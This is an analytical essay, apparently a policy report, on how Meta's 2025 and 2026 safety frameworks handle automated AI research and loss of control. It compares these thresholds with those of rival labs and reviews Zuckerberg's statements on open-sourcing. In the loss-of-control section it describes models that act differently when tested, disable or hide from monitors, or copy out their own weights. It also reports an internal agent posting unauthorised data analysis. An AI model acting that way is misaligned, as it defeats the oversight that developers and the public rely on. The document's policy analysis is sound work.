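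The week the framework came out, the Center for AI Policy criticised Meta for looking exclusively at misuse and neglecting how AI agents could lead to catastrophic risks, even though experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. The Center did not mention AI research, but a system that plans and runs its own experiments is the kind of agent it had in mind. Zach Stein-Perlman's short Effective Altruism Forum analysis, discussed earlier, appeared the same day as the framework. It listed the two domains the framework covered but did not object to the absence of AI research.

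Meta promised to test how well its mitigations hold up in models it does not plan to release externally, for instance by having people try to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions. The assessment takes account of the smaller number of users and the security around the model. These tests help guard against careless or malicious employees, but they would not show whether the model's research was accurate, whether anyone still understood it, or how much it was speeding up Meta's work. Because the model in the example was rated moderate risk, it could work on its own successor as soon as it was good enough to help.

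Developers have since begun to write rules for this period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and closely monitors its behaviour.

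Theft is a simpler problem, but the 2025 framework also leaves it unresolved. Meta's strict security rules begin at the high risk level, while security for a moderate-risk model depends on the release strategy. That makes sense for weights that Meta is about to post online. But if Meta kept the model private for commercial reasons, nothing in the table would require stronger security because of its research ability. Meta's general promise in Seoul to protect unreleased weights would still apply, but the framework would give staff no indication that these weights were especially worth stealing.

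### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Half of the twelve policies in METR's comparison covered AI research in some form. They came from Microsoft, Amazon, Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) and the three companies in the table below. The other six, including Meta's, left out AI research, although two of them, from xAI and the South Korean company Naver, covered loss of control. Meta's closest comparisons are the developers that competed with it to build the most advanced models. By the middle of 2025, those developers had the following thresholds.

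| Developer | Thresholds for AI research | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the effect of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: strong security controls. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Full automation of the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic"; beyond that, a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Stronger security and deployment standards, with a pause in development if Anthropic cannot meet them |
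| Google DeepMind | A substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling; or full automation of any Google AI research team's work at similar cost | Security matched to the assessed risk, and an internal review of the safety case before general release |

The model in the example would probably have reached OpenAI's high threshold, since an assistant that completes several days of research is at least as useful as a mid-career engineer. At that level, OpenAI's response is to protect the weights, which would effectively rule out an open release. Anthropic's lower threshold is harder to apply. An entry-level researcher does more than complete separate projects, so Anthropic could have argued that the model had automated most of the job but not all.

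As METR quotes it, Amazon's threshold applies when AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks, such as by speeding up work on weapons and cyberattacks. Meta cared about the same harms, so Amazon's example shows that a company can focus on concrete catastrophes and still set a separate threshold for AI research.

A written threshold could still rest on a poor test or a mistaken view of the danger. In February 2025 Google DeepMind classed AI research as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Collman and his co-authors thought this was a mistake because, in their view, the main danger is that the leading laboratories will use models to automate their own research and produce systems that nobody can control. Safeguards against outsiders would not prevent that. They write in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research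 Institute and are far more confident than most people in the field that superintelligence will bring disaster. But their criticism does not depend on that forecast, since anyone who thinks automated research could weaken human oversight has to care about what happens inside the company.

Google DeepMind later gave AI research its own set of thresholds, separate from misuse, in version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes in its December 2025 edition. The definition still refers to "the misuse of models", however. The acceleration threshold no longer gives a doubling as an example and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

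Anthropic's policy has become more specific. It now has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, which the company said in November 2026 that it had met.

OpenAI kept self-improvement as a category, and in August 2026 it still named self-improvement among the capabilities its framework was meant to address. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

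The threshold has had little outside checking. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator in the published safety report for GPT-5.5. Outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber abilities for OpenAI, but OpenAI alone judged whether the model was close to automating the company's own work.

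## Zuckerberg's July 2025 statements on open-sourcing superintelligence

On 30 July 2025, almost six months after Meta published a framework with no threshold for AI research, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of about 600 words. It opens with his claim that Meta had recently seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He described the improvement as slow but undeniable, and wrote that superintelligence was now in sight.

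Most of the letter is about what people might do with superintelligence. Zuckerberg imagined a personal assistant that knows its owner's goals and follows their day through smart glasses. He contrasted this with the approach of unnamed others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

Zuckerberg mentioned open source only once, near the end. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns", so the company would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

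Zuckerberg did not say what the concerns were or name a model, ability or test that had prompted them, and he did not mention Meta's own framework. He also did not connect the self-improvement mentioned in his opening lines with his caution about open source. Readers could reasonably infer a connection, but he might equally have been thinking of biological weapons or models that deceive their users.

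If he did mean self-improvement, the framework had no rule that Meta's staff could follow to keep his promise, so how careful Meta was would have depended on what executives decided about each model.

The letter also left Meta free to share superintelligence without publishing any weights. Zuckerberg wrote about bringing it to everyone and delivering technology to billions of people through Meta's products. People can use an assistant in WhatsApp, for example, without having access to the model's weights.

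### What he told investors the same day

Zuckerberg said more that afternoon on a call about Meta's financial results. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its infrastructure spending.

"I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed," Zuckerberg replied. He said Meta had always published some models and kept others private, and that he expected it to keep doing both and to remain a leader in open source.

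Zuckerberg also gave reasons for keeping a model closed. He said some models were becoming too big for most other people to use in practice, so Meta had to consider whether publishing one would be useful or would mainly help competitors. He then raised safety as a separate set of concerns that would arise "as you approach real superintelligence".

The order proves little, because Anmuth had asked about returns and the audience was investors. But in the letter Zuckerberg gave safety as the only reason to be careful, and within hours he gave investors a commercial reason too.

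His point about size was also weaker than it sounds. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier in 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Zuckerberg discussed Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with more than two trillion parameters that Meta had announced but not released. He acknowledged that the average developer would struggle to use such a large model, but he thought its value lay in distillation, or using a large model to train a smaller one. He estimated that the smaller model could keep 90 or 95% of the larger one's intelligence at a tenth of the size.

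A very large open model can still be useful to people who could never run it if someone with enough hardware distils it for them. Meta's competitors are among the organisations best placed to do that, so the worry about helping them is more convincing than the worry about practicality.

### AI agents that work on Meta's AI

On the call, Zuckerberg came closest to giving an example of self-improvement when he described work on the Facebook algorithm, which chooses what people see in their feeds. Teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve the algorithm. He called this "fairly profound", but added that it was happening in low volume and that he was not sure it had made much difference to the quarter's earnings.

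An agent that improves Facebook's recommendations does an engineer's work, but it doesn't improve itself or the language model it runs on. If this was what Zuckerberg had glimpsed, it was an early form of AI research automation, far short of a model that designs its own successor.

But self-improvement in the stronger sense was one of Meta's research aims. When Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which technical obstacles Meta most needed to overcome, Zuckerberg answered that a system fundamentally smarter than people could not learn only from people, so Meta would have to develop a way for it to improve itself. He did not want to go into detail about the research.

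In his earlier interview with Patel, Zuckerberg had said that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent specifically to advance research on Llama, and had connected them to its internal tools. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for these efforts. He expected it to go beyond autocomplete, so that he could give the system a goal and have it run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team".

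Patel raised with Zuckerberg the view that fully automating software engineering and AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, with years of progress happening in weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and gave it as a reason for Meta's work on coding. But he doubted that the change would be so sudden, because the chips, permits, buildings and power for a large data centre take time to arrange.

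He also described a project, which he thought was on the advertising team, to automate experiments on how Meta ranks ads. An AI system would study the company's past experiments and propose new ones. The team found that it already had more good ideas than it had the computing power and users to test. The AI's ideas would be of no use until they were better than the best human ones.

The example fits advertising, where a single test may need hundreds of thousands of people. It is less relevant to language model research, where many experiments need chips but no users.

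By mid-2025, Meta was building an AI research agent, but its safety framework set no limit on such agents. Zuckerberg's forecast falls short of full automation, because AI could write most of the code without taking over the rest of research. But Meta could hardly dismiss automated AI research as theoretical when its own staff were trying to create it and its chief executive expected to see much more of it within 18 months.

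### What he had said in 2024

Zuckerberg had good grounds for telling investors that his reservation was not new. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, he told Patel that he strongly favoured open source but had not committed Meta to releasing everything. He said Meta would not release a model if there was "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

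Patel asked what such a change might be. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, and said it depended on whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour once a model showed it. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights could train the mitigation away. Zuckerberg agreed this was a problem, but worried more about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company having much stronger AI than everyone else. He thought good open models were probably the best protection against that.

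Patel also said he wished Meta had a written framework listing the concrete findings that would stop an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on present harms such as violence and fraud. A month later, in Seoul, the company promised to write such a framework.

In the 2024 interview, Patel came close to raising the danger of openly releasing an AI researcher when he asked whether a country with a great deal of computing power could use Llama 4 to make something much smarter. Zuckerberg expected some of this to happen, but he thought a model's architecture, its basic design, limited how far anyone could improve it. He thought people could optimise what Meta had given them, but would then have to wait for the next big advance.

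That is a reasonable answer for a model that others can only retrain. It fails for a model that is good at AI research, which could help its new owner find the next architecture. That ability would plausibly count as the "qualitative change" Zuckerberg had in mind, although he did not suggest it himself.

He was much less guarded in his July 2024 essay arguing for openness, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compares with his remarks on the call. He argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives because, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors with less of it in check. He also wrote that AI development would stay very competitive, so publishing one model would not give away a massive lead.

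The 2025 letter differs little from the April 2024 interview, but much more from the essay. In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg presented open release as the safer course and played down its benefit to competitors. In 2025 he said that open release might have to be limited for safety, and he told investors that the benefit to competitors was a reason for keeping a model closed.

Zuckerberg did not explain why the earlier arguments no longer held. The safety argument assumes that nobody gets far ahead of everyone else, but a government or company that used an open model to automate its research might do so. Making this point in the letter would have given his "novel safety concerns" some content.

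### Reports that Meta might close its strongest model

Two weeks before the letter, the New York Times reported that Meta was considering a closed model for other reasons. The discussion took place in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. When it was created on 30 June, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI businesses and projects under it and appointed Alexandr Wang as the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Wang had run Scale AI, which labels training data. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that developing superintelligence was "coming into sight".

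According to the Times report, Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open-source model, and developing a closed model instead. *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), a summary published the same day, 14 July, adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Teams stopped running new tests on it after Meta announced the lab. The discussions were preliminary, and any change would need Zuckerberg's approval.

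Analytics India Magazine likewise attributed the delay to Behemoth's performance. Neither account suggests that Meta had found the model dangerous. A company normally has more reason to fear openly releasing a model that performs better than expected, and Behemoth had performed worse.

*Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, a post by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, includes Meta's response. "Our position on open source AI is unchanged," a spokesperson said, adding that Meta would continue to release leading open models, had not released everything in the past, and expected to keep training both open and closed models. Zuckerberg gave investors almost the same answer two weeks later, so the company had settled on this answer before he published his letter.

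Siegler did not believe it. He wrote that a closed model from the new laboratory would be a massive change from the strategy Zuckerberg had set out a year earlier, though perhaps also the right one. Meta had hoped that outside developers would improve Llama until it became the industry standard, but this had not happened. Potential partners had declined to help pay for a model they could get for free, and DeepSeek may have used Llama to build something better.

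Siegler expected Meta to end up like its competitors, with its most advanced models closed and some older or smaller ones open. This was close to what happened in August 2026, when Meta published Muse Glimmer, a series of smaller models distilled from the closed Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026).

### How commentators understood the letter

Some of the press accepted the safety explanation and went further than Zuckerberg had. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* reported that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models to the public and that its AI was refining its own abilities without human input, neither of which Zuckerberg had written. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) said only that the drive to superintelligence could lead Meta to play down open source.

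There is some reason to take Zuckerberg's concern seriously. He had stated it in April 2024, before Llama 4 disappointed people and while Meta was still enthusiastically publishing its models. His concern was also about the future, and it is reasonable to worry about releasing superintelligence without a worrying test result today. But if safety had been the main reason for a change in 2025, Meta would probably have started measuring the danger or written a rule about it. Meta did not replace its framework until April 2026.

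A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025), published the day after the call, treated the change as a matter of business strategy. Some analysts thought Meta was increasing its commitment to AI, but the columnist saw a "critical pivot" away from an open Llama. In the columnist's view, Zuckerberg's statements had helped Meta through a transition that might otherwise have looked like an embarrassing admission that its first approach was failing.

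Zuckerberg's own account of his motives supports this reading better than anything his critics wrote. In 2024 Patel asked whether he would publish a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us," he answered. For example, Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because the industry adopted them and prices fell. It did not publish the code for Instagram, because it tended not to give away its products. He could imagine the model becoming "more of the product itself", which would make the decision harder because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity.

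A personal superintelligence that knows its user and runs in Meta's apps and glasses is much more like Instagram than like a server design. The cost had also grown, and on the July 2025 call Meta said it expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion that year, much of it on AI infrastructure.

There was also a commercial argument for open release. Nolan (2025) noted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* that Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue in the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. That was still true in July 2025, when Meta made nearly all its money from advertising. Even if Zuckerberg had a commercial motive for closing a model, his safety concern could also have been sincere.

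Zuckerberg and Meta's spokesperson maintained that nothing had changed. Nolan partly supported them, recalling that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room" in the 2024 interview. ITdaily's *Is Meta Reversing its Stance on Open-Source AI?* reported that Zuckerberg denied making a U-turn, but called it striking that Meta was now citing security as an argument against openness after promoting open-source AI for so long.

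Zuckerberg's denial is accurate about his formal commitments but misleading about what he had emphasized. In the 2025 interview with Patel, months before the letter, he had described Meta's approach as building the models it wanted and then open-sourcing them. He worried that other companies were publishing models only to compete with Meta and might stop if Meta stopped. He also said that Android had started as an open system and become steadily more closed, and that AI could go the same way. A listener would have expected Meta to keep its best models open for some time.

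Some supporters of open source saw the change as a betrayal. On the day of the letter, Engadget raised the possibility of a "flip flop" and thought Zuckerberg was preparing for Meta's superintelligence to be much less open. A personal blog post from April 2026 was harsher. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto (2026)* attacked the closed release of Muse Spark as something he had called a strategic mistake in 2024, and blamed the release on the poor reception of Llama 4 and the reorganisation that followed.

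The 2024 essay is the best evidence for this view. Developers who built on Llama after reading it had reason to expect comparable open successors. But Zuckerberg had said publicly three months before the essay that he was not promising to release everything, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August that Meta would resume releasing some open models.

The commercial reading best explains Meta's actions in 2025. It fits the timing of the Behemoth discussions, the reported reason for the model's delay and the worry about competitors that Zuckerberg shared with investors. His concern about safety may well have been real, but Meta published nothing that year showing that it affected a decision about any particular model.

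### A closed successor to Llama

In late 2025, the reports shifted from Behemoth to a new model code-named Avocado. It was expected to succeed Llama and might be closed. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* described growing speculation that Meta could reverse its policy of letting others modify its frontier models. Meta had planned to release Avocado in March 2026 but delayed it.

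On 6 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta intended to publish open versions of its next models, although Wang had indicated that some of the largest would stay proprietary. Meta was preparing to keep those models closed even though, according to Axios' sources, it knew its new models might not match upcoming ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in every area. Later that week, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights.

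## How the April 2026 framework made AI research a tested capability

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its rules, replaced the 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, the week Meta launched Muse Spark. It added loss of control to the catastrophic risks it covers, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Within that new domain, Meta set its first threshold for AI research. A model can now receive a high or critical risk rating for its ability to do AI research, even if it would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon.

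Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the next day, describes the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description fits what Meta tests for, but the company also relaxed its rules for handling models found to be dangerous.

### How loss of control met the criteria

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system with significant influence on the world, and have no workable way to regain that power. Meta's four criteria for including an outcome are almost unchanged, and it still requires a scenario that testers can simulate. That requirement was probably the main obstacle to including loss of control in 2025, because nobody can simulate a disaster caused by a system that does not exist yet.

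Meta got around this by choosing an earlier outcome, the failure of control mechanisms, which are the technical and organisational measures people use to keep an AI system in check. It thought many of the harms an uncontrolled AI might cause were impossible to foresee. But many possible disasters involve the failure of the same few mechanisms, and testers can measure whether a model threatens one of them. Meta assumed that catastrophic harm would eventually follow such a failure, since it is unrealistic to expect a system nobody controls always to behave as intended.

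This partly answers the complaint by Collman and his co-authors that Meta excluded every danger its staff could not describe in advance, because Meta no longer needs to know how a disaster would unfold. But a failed control mechanism is not itself a catastrophe, so the new outcomes meet the "catastrophic" criterion only if the assumption about eventual harm is right.

Meta chose two mechanisms: its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor it in use. AI research falls under the first. In Meta's scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities and behaviours emerge faster than "the organization's evaluation processes" can handle them. Autonomous AI research and development would make this possible, and Meta describes that ability as consistently completing tasks that represent a researcher's work on advancing AI.

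If Meta needed three months to test a model thoroughly, and its automated researchers began to produce a much better model every month, each model would be three versions old by the time testing finished. Meta would have to slow down or deploy models it had not properly examined.

Meta also treats as a separate scenario the possibility that evaluation fails because a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. In the monitoring scenarios, a model disables the systems that monitor it or learns to hide its behaviour from them.

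Meta left two other mechanisms for further research because it did not yet know how to test them. One is human oversight, which could erode if an organisation relies on AI so heavily that its staff lose the skill to check the AI's work. The other is containment, which fails if a model copies its own weights out of the company or acquires computing power for itself. The erosion of oversight is highly relevant to automated research, but Meta's new test measures only whether a model can do research, not whether anyone at the company still understands that research.

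### The checkpoint and the enhanced test

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. It first uses a fairly easy "capability checkpoint" to pick out the models that need a closer look, then a harder "enhanced evaluation" to assess whether those models would contribute to a threat scenario.

For AI research, a model reaches the checkpoint if it can autonomously and consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such tasks two or more hours. Time spent learning an unfamiliar tool does not count toward the two hours. A model that reaches none of the loss-of-control checkpoints is rated moderate or lower in that domain, and Meta requires no specific safeguards for it.

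Software engineering is only part of AI research, but it is a reasonable first filter, since a model that cannot write and repair a program for two hours is unlikely to run a research project. Weak testing could make a strong model appear less capable than it is, so Meta promises to give its agents suitable tools and a generous token budget, and to review their transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix.

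Meta put no number on "consistently", though it did set one for cyberattacks, where a model moves to harder tests if it scores at least 75% in any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing almost half of the research tasks of about this length, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is consistent. Elsewhere, Meta describes the same checkpoint as completing such tasks "in most cases", which suggests that a little over half might be enough.

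The enhanced test applies to models that reach the checkpoint. A model meets this test if it can do, without help, the kind of research that Meta's senior research engineers do to make models more capable, "and/or" if it makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. This most naturally means that either condition is enough, though the wording is open to dispute.

Meta's research standard is higher than some competitors'. OpenAI's lower threshold refers to a mid-career research engineer and Anthropic's to an entry-level researcher. Meta did not publish the tasks, the success rate a model needs or how long the tasks should take. A model might speed up research enormously without matching a senior engineer, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model that works at the level of a competent junior engineer.

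Meta's *KernelEvolve*, a post dated 2 April 2026, five days before the new framework, describes an AI agent that does one part of AI research. It writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. The agent searches through hundreds of alternatives, tests each one and feeds the results back to a language model. Meta reported that the best of these kernels performed better than those written by human experts.

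Automated kernel improvement probably does not reach the threshold, because it is a narrow task with an automatic score, and a senior engineer also has to decide which problems are worth solving. But every experiment that uses faster kernels needs less computing time. A company could greatly speed up its research by automating a series of such tasks, even if each was too narrow to count as a senior engineer's work.

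Meta also tests what a model tends to do (its propensities), as well as what it can do. Its examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. These limits apply once a model can complete most of the two-hour tasks. Taken literally, the 50% limit would allow a model to misbehave in half of the test's cases. Such tests are usually designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower, but 50% is still a lenient limit for a model that may run experiments unattended.

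### When AI progress counts as faster

In footnote 8 of the framework, Meta explains how it would recognise that AI progress was substantially accelerating. The measure uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A model saturates a benchmark when its score is so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good models. Meta's measure has two conditions, which have to hold across several important domains:

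- The model saturates benchmarks in each domain no more than six months after their public release.
- The same pattern holds consistently for at least two of the latest benchmarks in that domain, released within an 18-month period.

Meta's examples of domains are mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, multimodal reasoning (combining text with images or sound) and agentic task completion. A model would need to saturate four recent benchmarks if there were only two domains, and eight if there were all four.

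Meta's six-month limit is demanding, given that models took far longer to master two well-known benchmarks even during a period of very rapid progress. Researchers published MATH, a collection of competition problems, in March 2021, when the best models solved fewer than 10% of them. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024, three and a half years later, or seven times Meta's limit. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on GPQA's most carefully selected questions in November 2025, after two years, or four times the limit.

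Both benchmarks are old, and today's models can master a new one much sooner. But the measure would be hard to meet even if models mastered every benchmark quickly, because the footnote refers to "the model", which in context means the one Meta is testing. Neither of the models in these examples was Meta's. Read literally, the footnote excludes a run of quick successes by OpenAI's or Google's models, even though Meta's evaluators would have just as much reason to worry.

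To satisfy the measure by itself, a model would have to saturate two benchmarks in each domain while both were less than six months old. If nobody had published two new mathematics benchmarks in the previous six months, the model could not meet the condition for mathematics. Benchmark designers also respond to better models by writing harder problems, so the time to saturation can stay the same while progress speeds up.

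The measure also does not show what caused the acceleration. The threshold concerns a model that "results in" faster progress, but a model that masters several new benchmarks may only be the product of people doing faster research. A model that greatly helps researchers could have ordinary scores, and its effect would appear months later in its successors. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models is closer to what Meta needs because it compares two rates of improvement directly.

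Meta calls its measure reasonable "at this stage". The definition is rough but better than none, and outsiders can often check it against public benchmark scores. But the measure would probably reveal an acceleration late, so the research tasks are more useful as a warning.

### What Meta tightened and what it relaxed

Meta appended a change log to the framework. The main changes to the three risk levels are these:

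| Level | 2025 instruction | 2026 instruction | 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
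| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario |

The new standard is much easier to meet. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, whereas the old critical level required the model to be an essential factor. Meta also changed "would" to "could". A model that makes a catastrophe considerably easier can now be high risk, or critical if the danger arises during development, even if other models offer the same help.

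Meta also partly corrected the baseline that had allowed risk to rise gradually. Under the 2025 framework, a dangerous model could look harmless when compared with an equally dangerous rival. The new cyber scenarios compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI, and an outcome now counts as new if nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI. The correction is incomplete, however, because the control group in an uplift study, as Meta defines it, still has access to existing AI models.

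The instructions, however, became less strict. Employees and outsiders can easily understand the earlier "stop" and "do not release", while the new "develop with mitigations" encourages staff to find a way to continue. The difference is smaller in practice. Meta's 2025 rules already allowed development of a critical-risk model to resume once it had adequate mitigations, and they required staff to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate. In 2026 Meta still requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deployment. For development, the new table requires only risks "within acceptable levels", although the accompanying text again says moderate or lower.

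The rules on access changed more. Meta dropped its limits on who could use a critical or high-risk model, and now promises heightened access controls without saying who may have access. The people in charge now decide how widely Meta can use a high-risk automated AI researcher internally, which the old rule would have limited.

How much protection "deploy with mitigations" gives depends on the quality of the mitigations. Meta's example for biological weapons uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Meta would want a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. A model could therefore meet the example's standard while failing on up to 60% of the requests when testers use those methods.

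Meta has since deployed Muse Wonder on this basis. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the high risk level for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards in place, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. It offers the model through its own services, where it can maintain them.

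The new version is also clearer about who decides. In 2025 Meta had referred only to an unnamed leadership team. Now the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk assign the risk level, and they can approve a deployment or ask for more tests and safeguards. But the director works under the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also leads the laboratory that builds the models, and no outside body has to approve their decision.

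### The research model under the 2026 rules

Under the 2025 rules, a model that could do several days of AI research unaided was rated moderate and was to be released. The 2026 rules would treat such a model very differently from the start.

A model falls within the framework if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the three risk domains, including loss of control, or if Meta used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. Meta then measures how well the model does software engineering. A model that can work for days would easily pass the two-hour checkpoint.

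The model would probably meet the enhanced test. It can take a question, run the experiments and report a result that a skilled researcher would accept, which covers much of a senior research engineer's work, though Meta could argue that a senior engineer also chooses the questions. If the testers accepted the results as representative, they would conclude that the model could substantially contribute to the acceleration scenario.

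Meta would then do more threat modelling and prepare a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) to decide whether the rating should be high or critical. The rating would be high if the danger came from deployment, which Meta defines to include use by its own staff. It would be critical if continuing to develop the model could itself contribute to the danger, for example because the model was helping to improve its own training or tools.

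The cyber tests might also block the model. In the earlier example, people using Meta's model did no better than a control group using rival models. Now, a high enough score on simple hacking challenges would give the model a provisional high rating until Meta had run harder tests, and Meta would not deploy it in the meantime. The loss-of-control section has no equivalent hold for a model that has reached the checkpoint and is waiting for the enhanced test.

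The April 2026 framework is an improvement because it requires Meta to measure a model's research ability and attaches consequences to a bad result. Whether Meta could still publish the weights depends on what it accepts as a mitigation.

### What survives once the weights are public

Meta says its standards apply whether a frontier model is open, closed or available through a controlled interface. For open weights, it correctly assumes that an adversary can change the model's behaviour by training it further, so Meta cannot rely on the model's refusals.

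Refusals are also a poor fit for AI research. A model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and inconvenience few people, but a model that refused to write training code or analyse an experiment would be useless to the developers Meta wants to attract.

Meta plans four kinds of mitigation for loss of control: better detection of worrying behaviour, safety cases, ways to keep models easy to monitor, and mechanisms to track how autonomous research affects the pace of AI progress. Meta's detection and tracking would not reach copies on other people's machines. A recipient could retrain a copy in ways that made its reasoning harder to follow, and the safety case would describe only the version Meta had tested.

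Testing before release is more reliable. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it promises to train the model further in the relevant domain to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. For AI research, this would mean training it on research tasks to see how good it could become. The result would help Meta decide whether to publish the weights, the one decision a recipient cannot undo. But Meta's testers have limited time and computing power. A government or a large competitor might train the model for much longer and could use the model's own research to improve it.

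Even an accurate estimate would help only if Meta counted what recipients might do as part of the danger, and there are good reasons to think it does not. Meta introduces the two control mechanisms as "our ability" to understand systems before deployment and to oversee them in operation, and the research tasks represent the work of an engineer at Meta. The company also expects loss of control to be about as likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. This makes sense if the danger is that Meta's own evaluators fall behind, but less sense if the danger includes other laboratories, because publishing the weights would increase the number that could lose control.

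Some of Meta's wording supports a broader reading. Meta defines loss of control as something that happens to "humans", and the acceleration scenario refers to "the organization", which could be any organisation. A model can also be rated moderate only if it is unable to contribute to a threat scenario "across plausible deployment and development scenarios", and a competitor could plausibly download the model and use it to speed up its own work.

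The outcome in this example could depend on which reading applies. If only Meta's evaluation matters, the company could reduce the risk by hiring more evaluators, limiting its own use of the model or waiting longer between releases. It might then rate the remaining risk as moderate and publish the weights, although none of these steps would affect what others did with the weights. If other organisations count, Meta would have to show that recipients could also keep up with what they built, which it has no obvious way to do for a model anyone can download.

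The narrower reading fits the text better, so the framework gives Meta a reason to be careful about using an automated AI researcher itself but no clear rule against giving one to others. Meta could still refuse to publish, since it says final decisions may take other factors into account.

### Reports on internal use

Automated research begins inside a company, and Meta now promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use. It will give "relevant authorities" a summary of these assessments "as appropriate", with faster updates if capabilities in the areas the framework covers improve at an unprecedented rate. The reports will rely on monitoring and on tests designed for internal deployment.

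The 2025 framework had nothing like this. The acceleration scenario describes an unusually rapid rise in research ability, and a government that learned of such a rise early could at least ask questions. But the summaries go to authorities, not the public. Outsiders may learn something from the preparedness report, Meta's published account of a model's tests and safeguards, which must include evidence of risks observed during internal deployment. But Meta publishes this report when it releases a model, so a model that stays inside the company might never have one.

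Meta's definition of deployment should, in principle, keep staff from using a high-risk model until safeguards have reduced the risk. But Meta says that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and it does not list which ones apply to internal use. In the section on chemical and biological risks, it commits only to withholding a high-risk model "externally".

A few weeks before the revision, an internal Meta agent apparently posted an unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum, which set off a "Sev 1" security incident, according to Harvey (2026) in *This Week in AI*. This was a small-scale failure of control and was unrelated to AI research. It may have made it easier to argue for internal reporting, but Meta did not link it to the new framework.

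### Whether new laws prompted the revision

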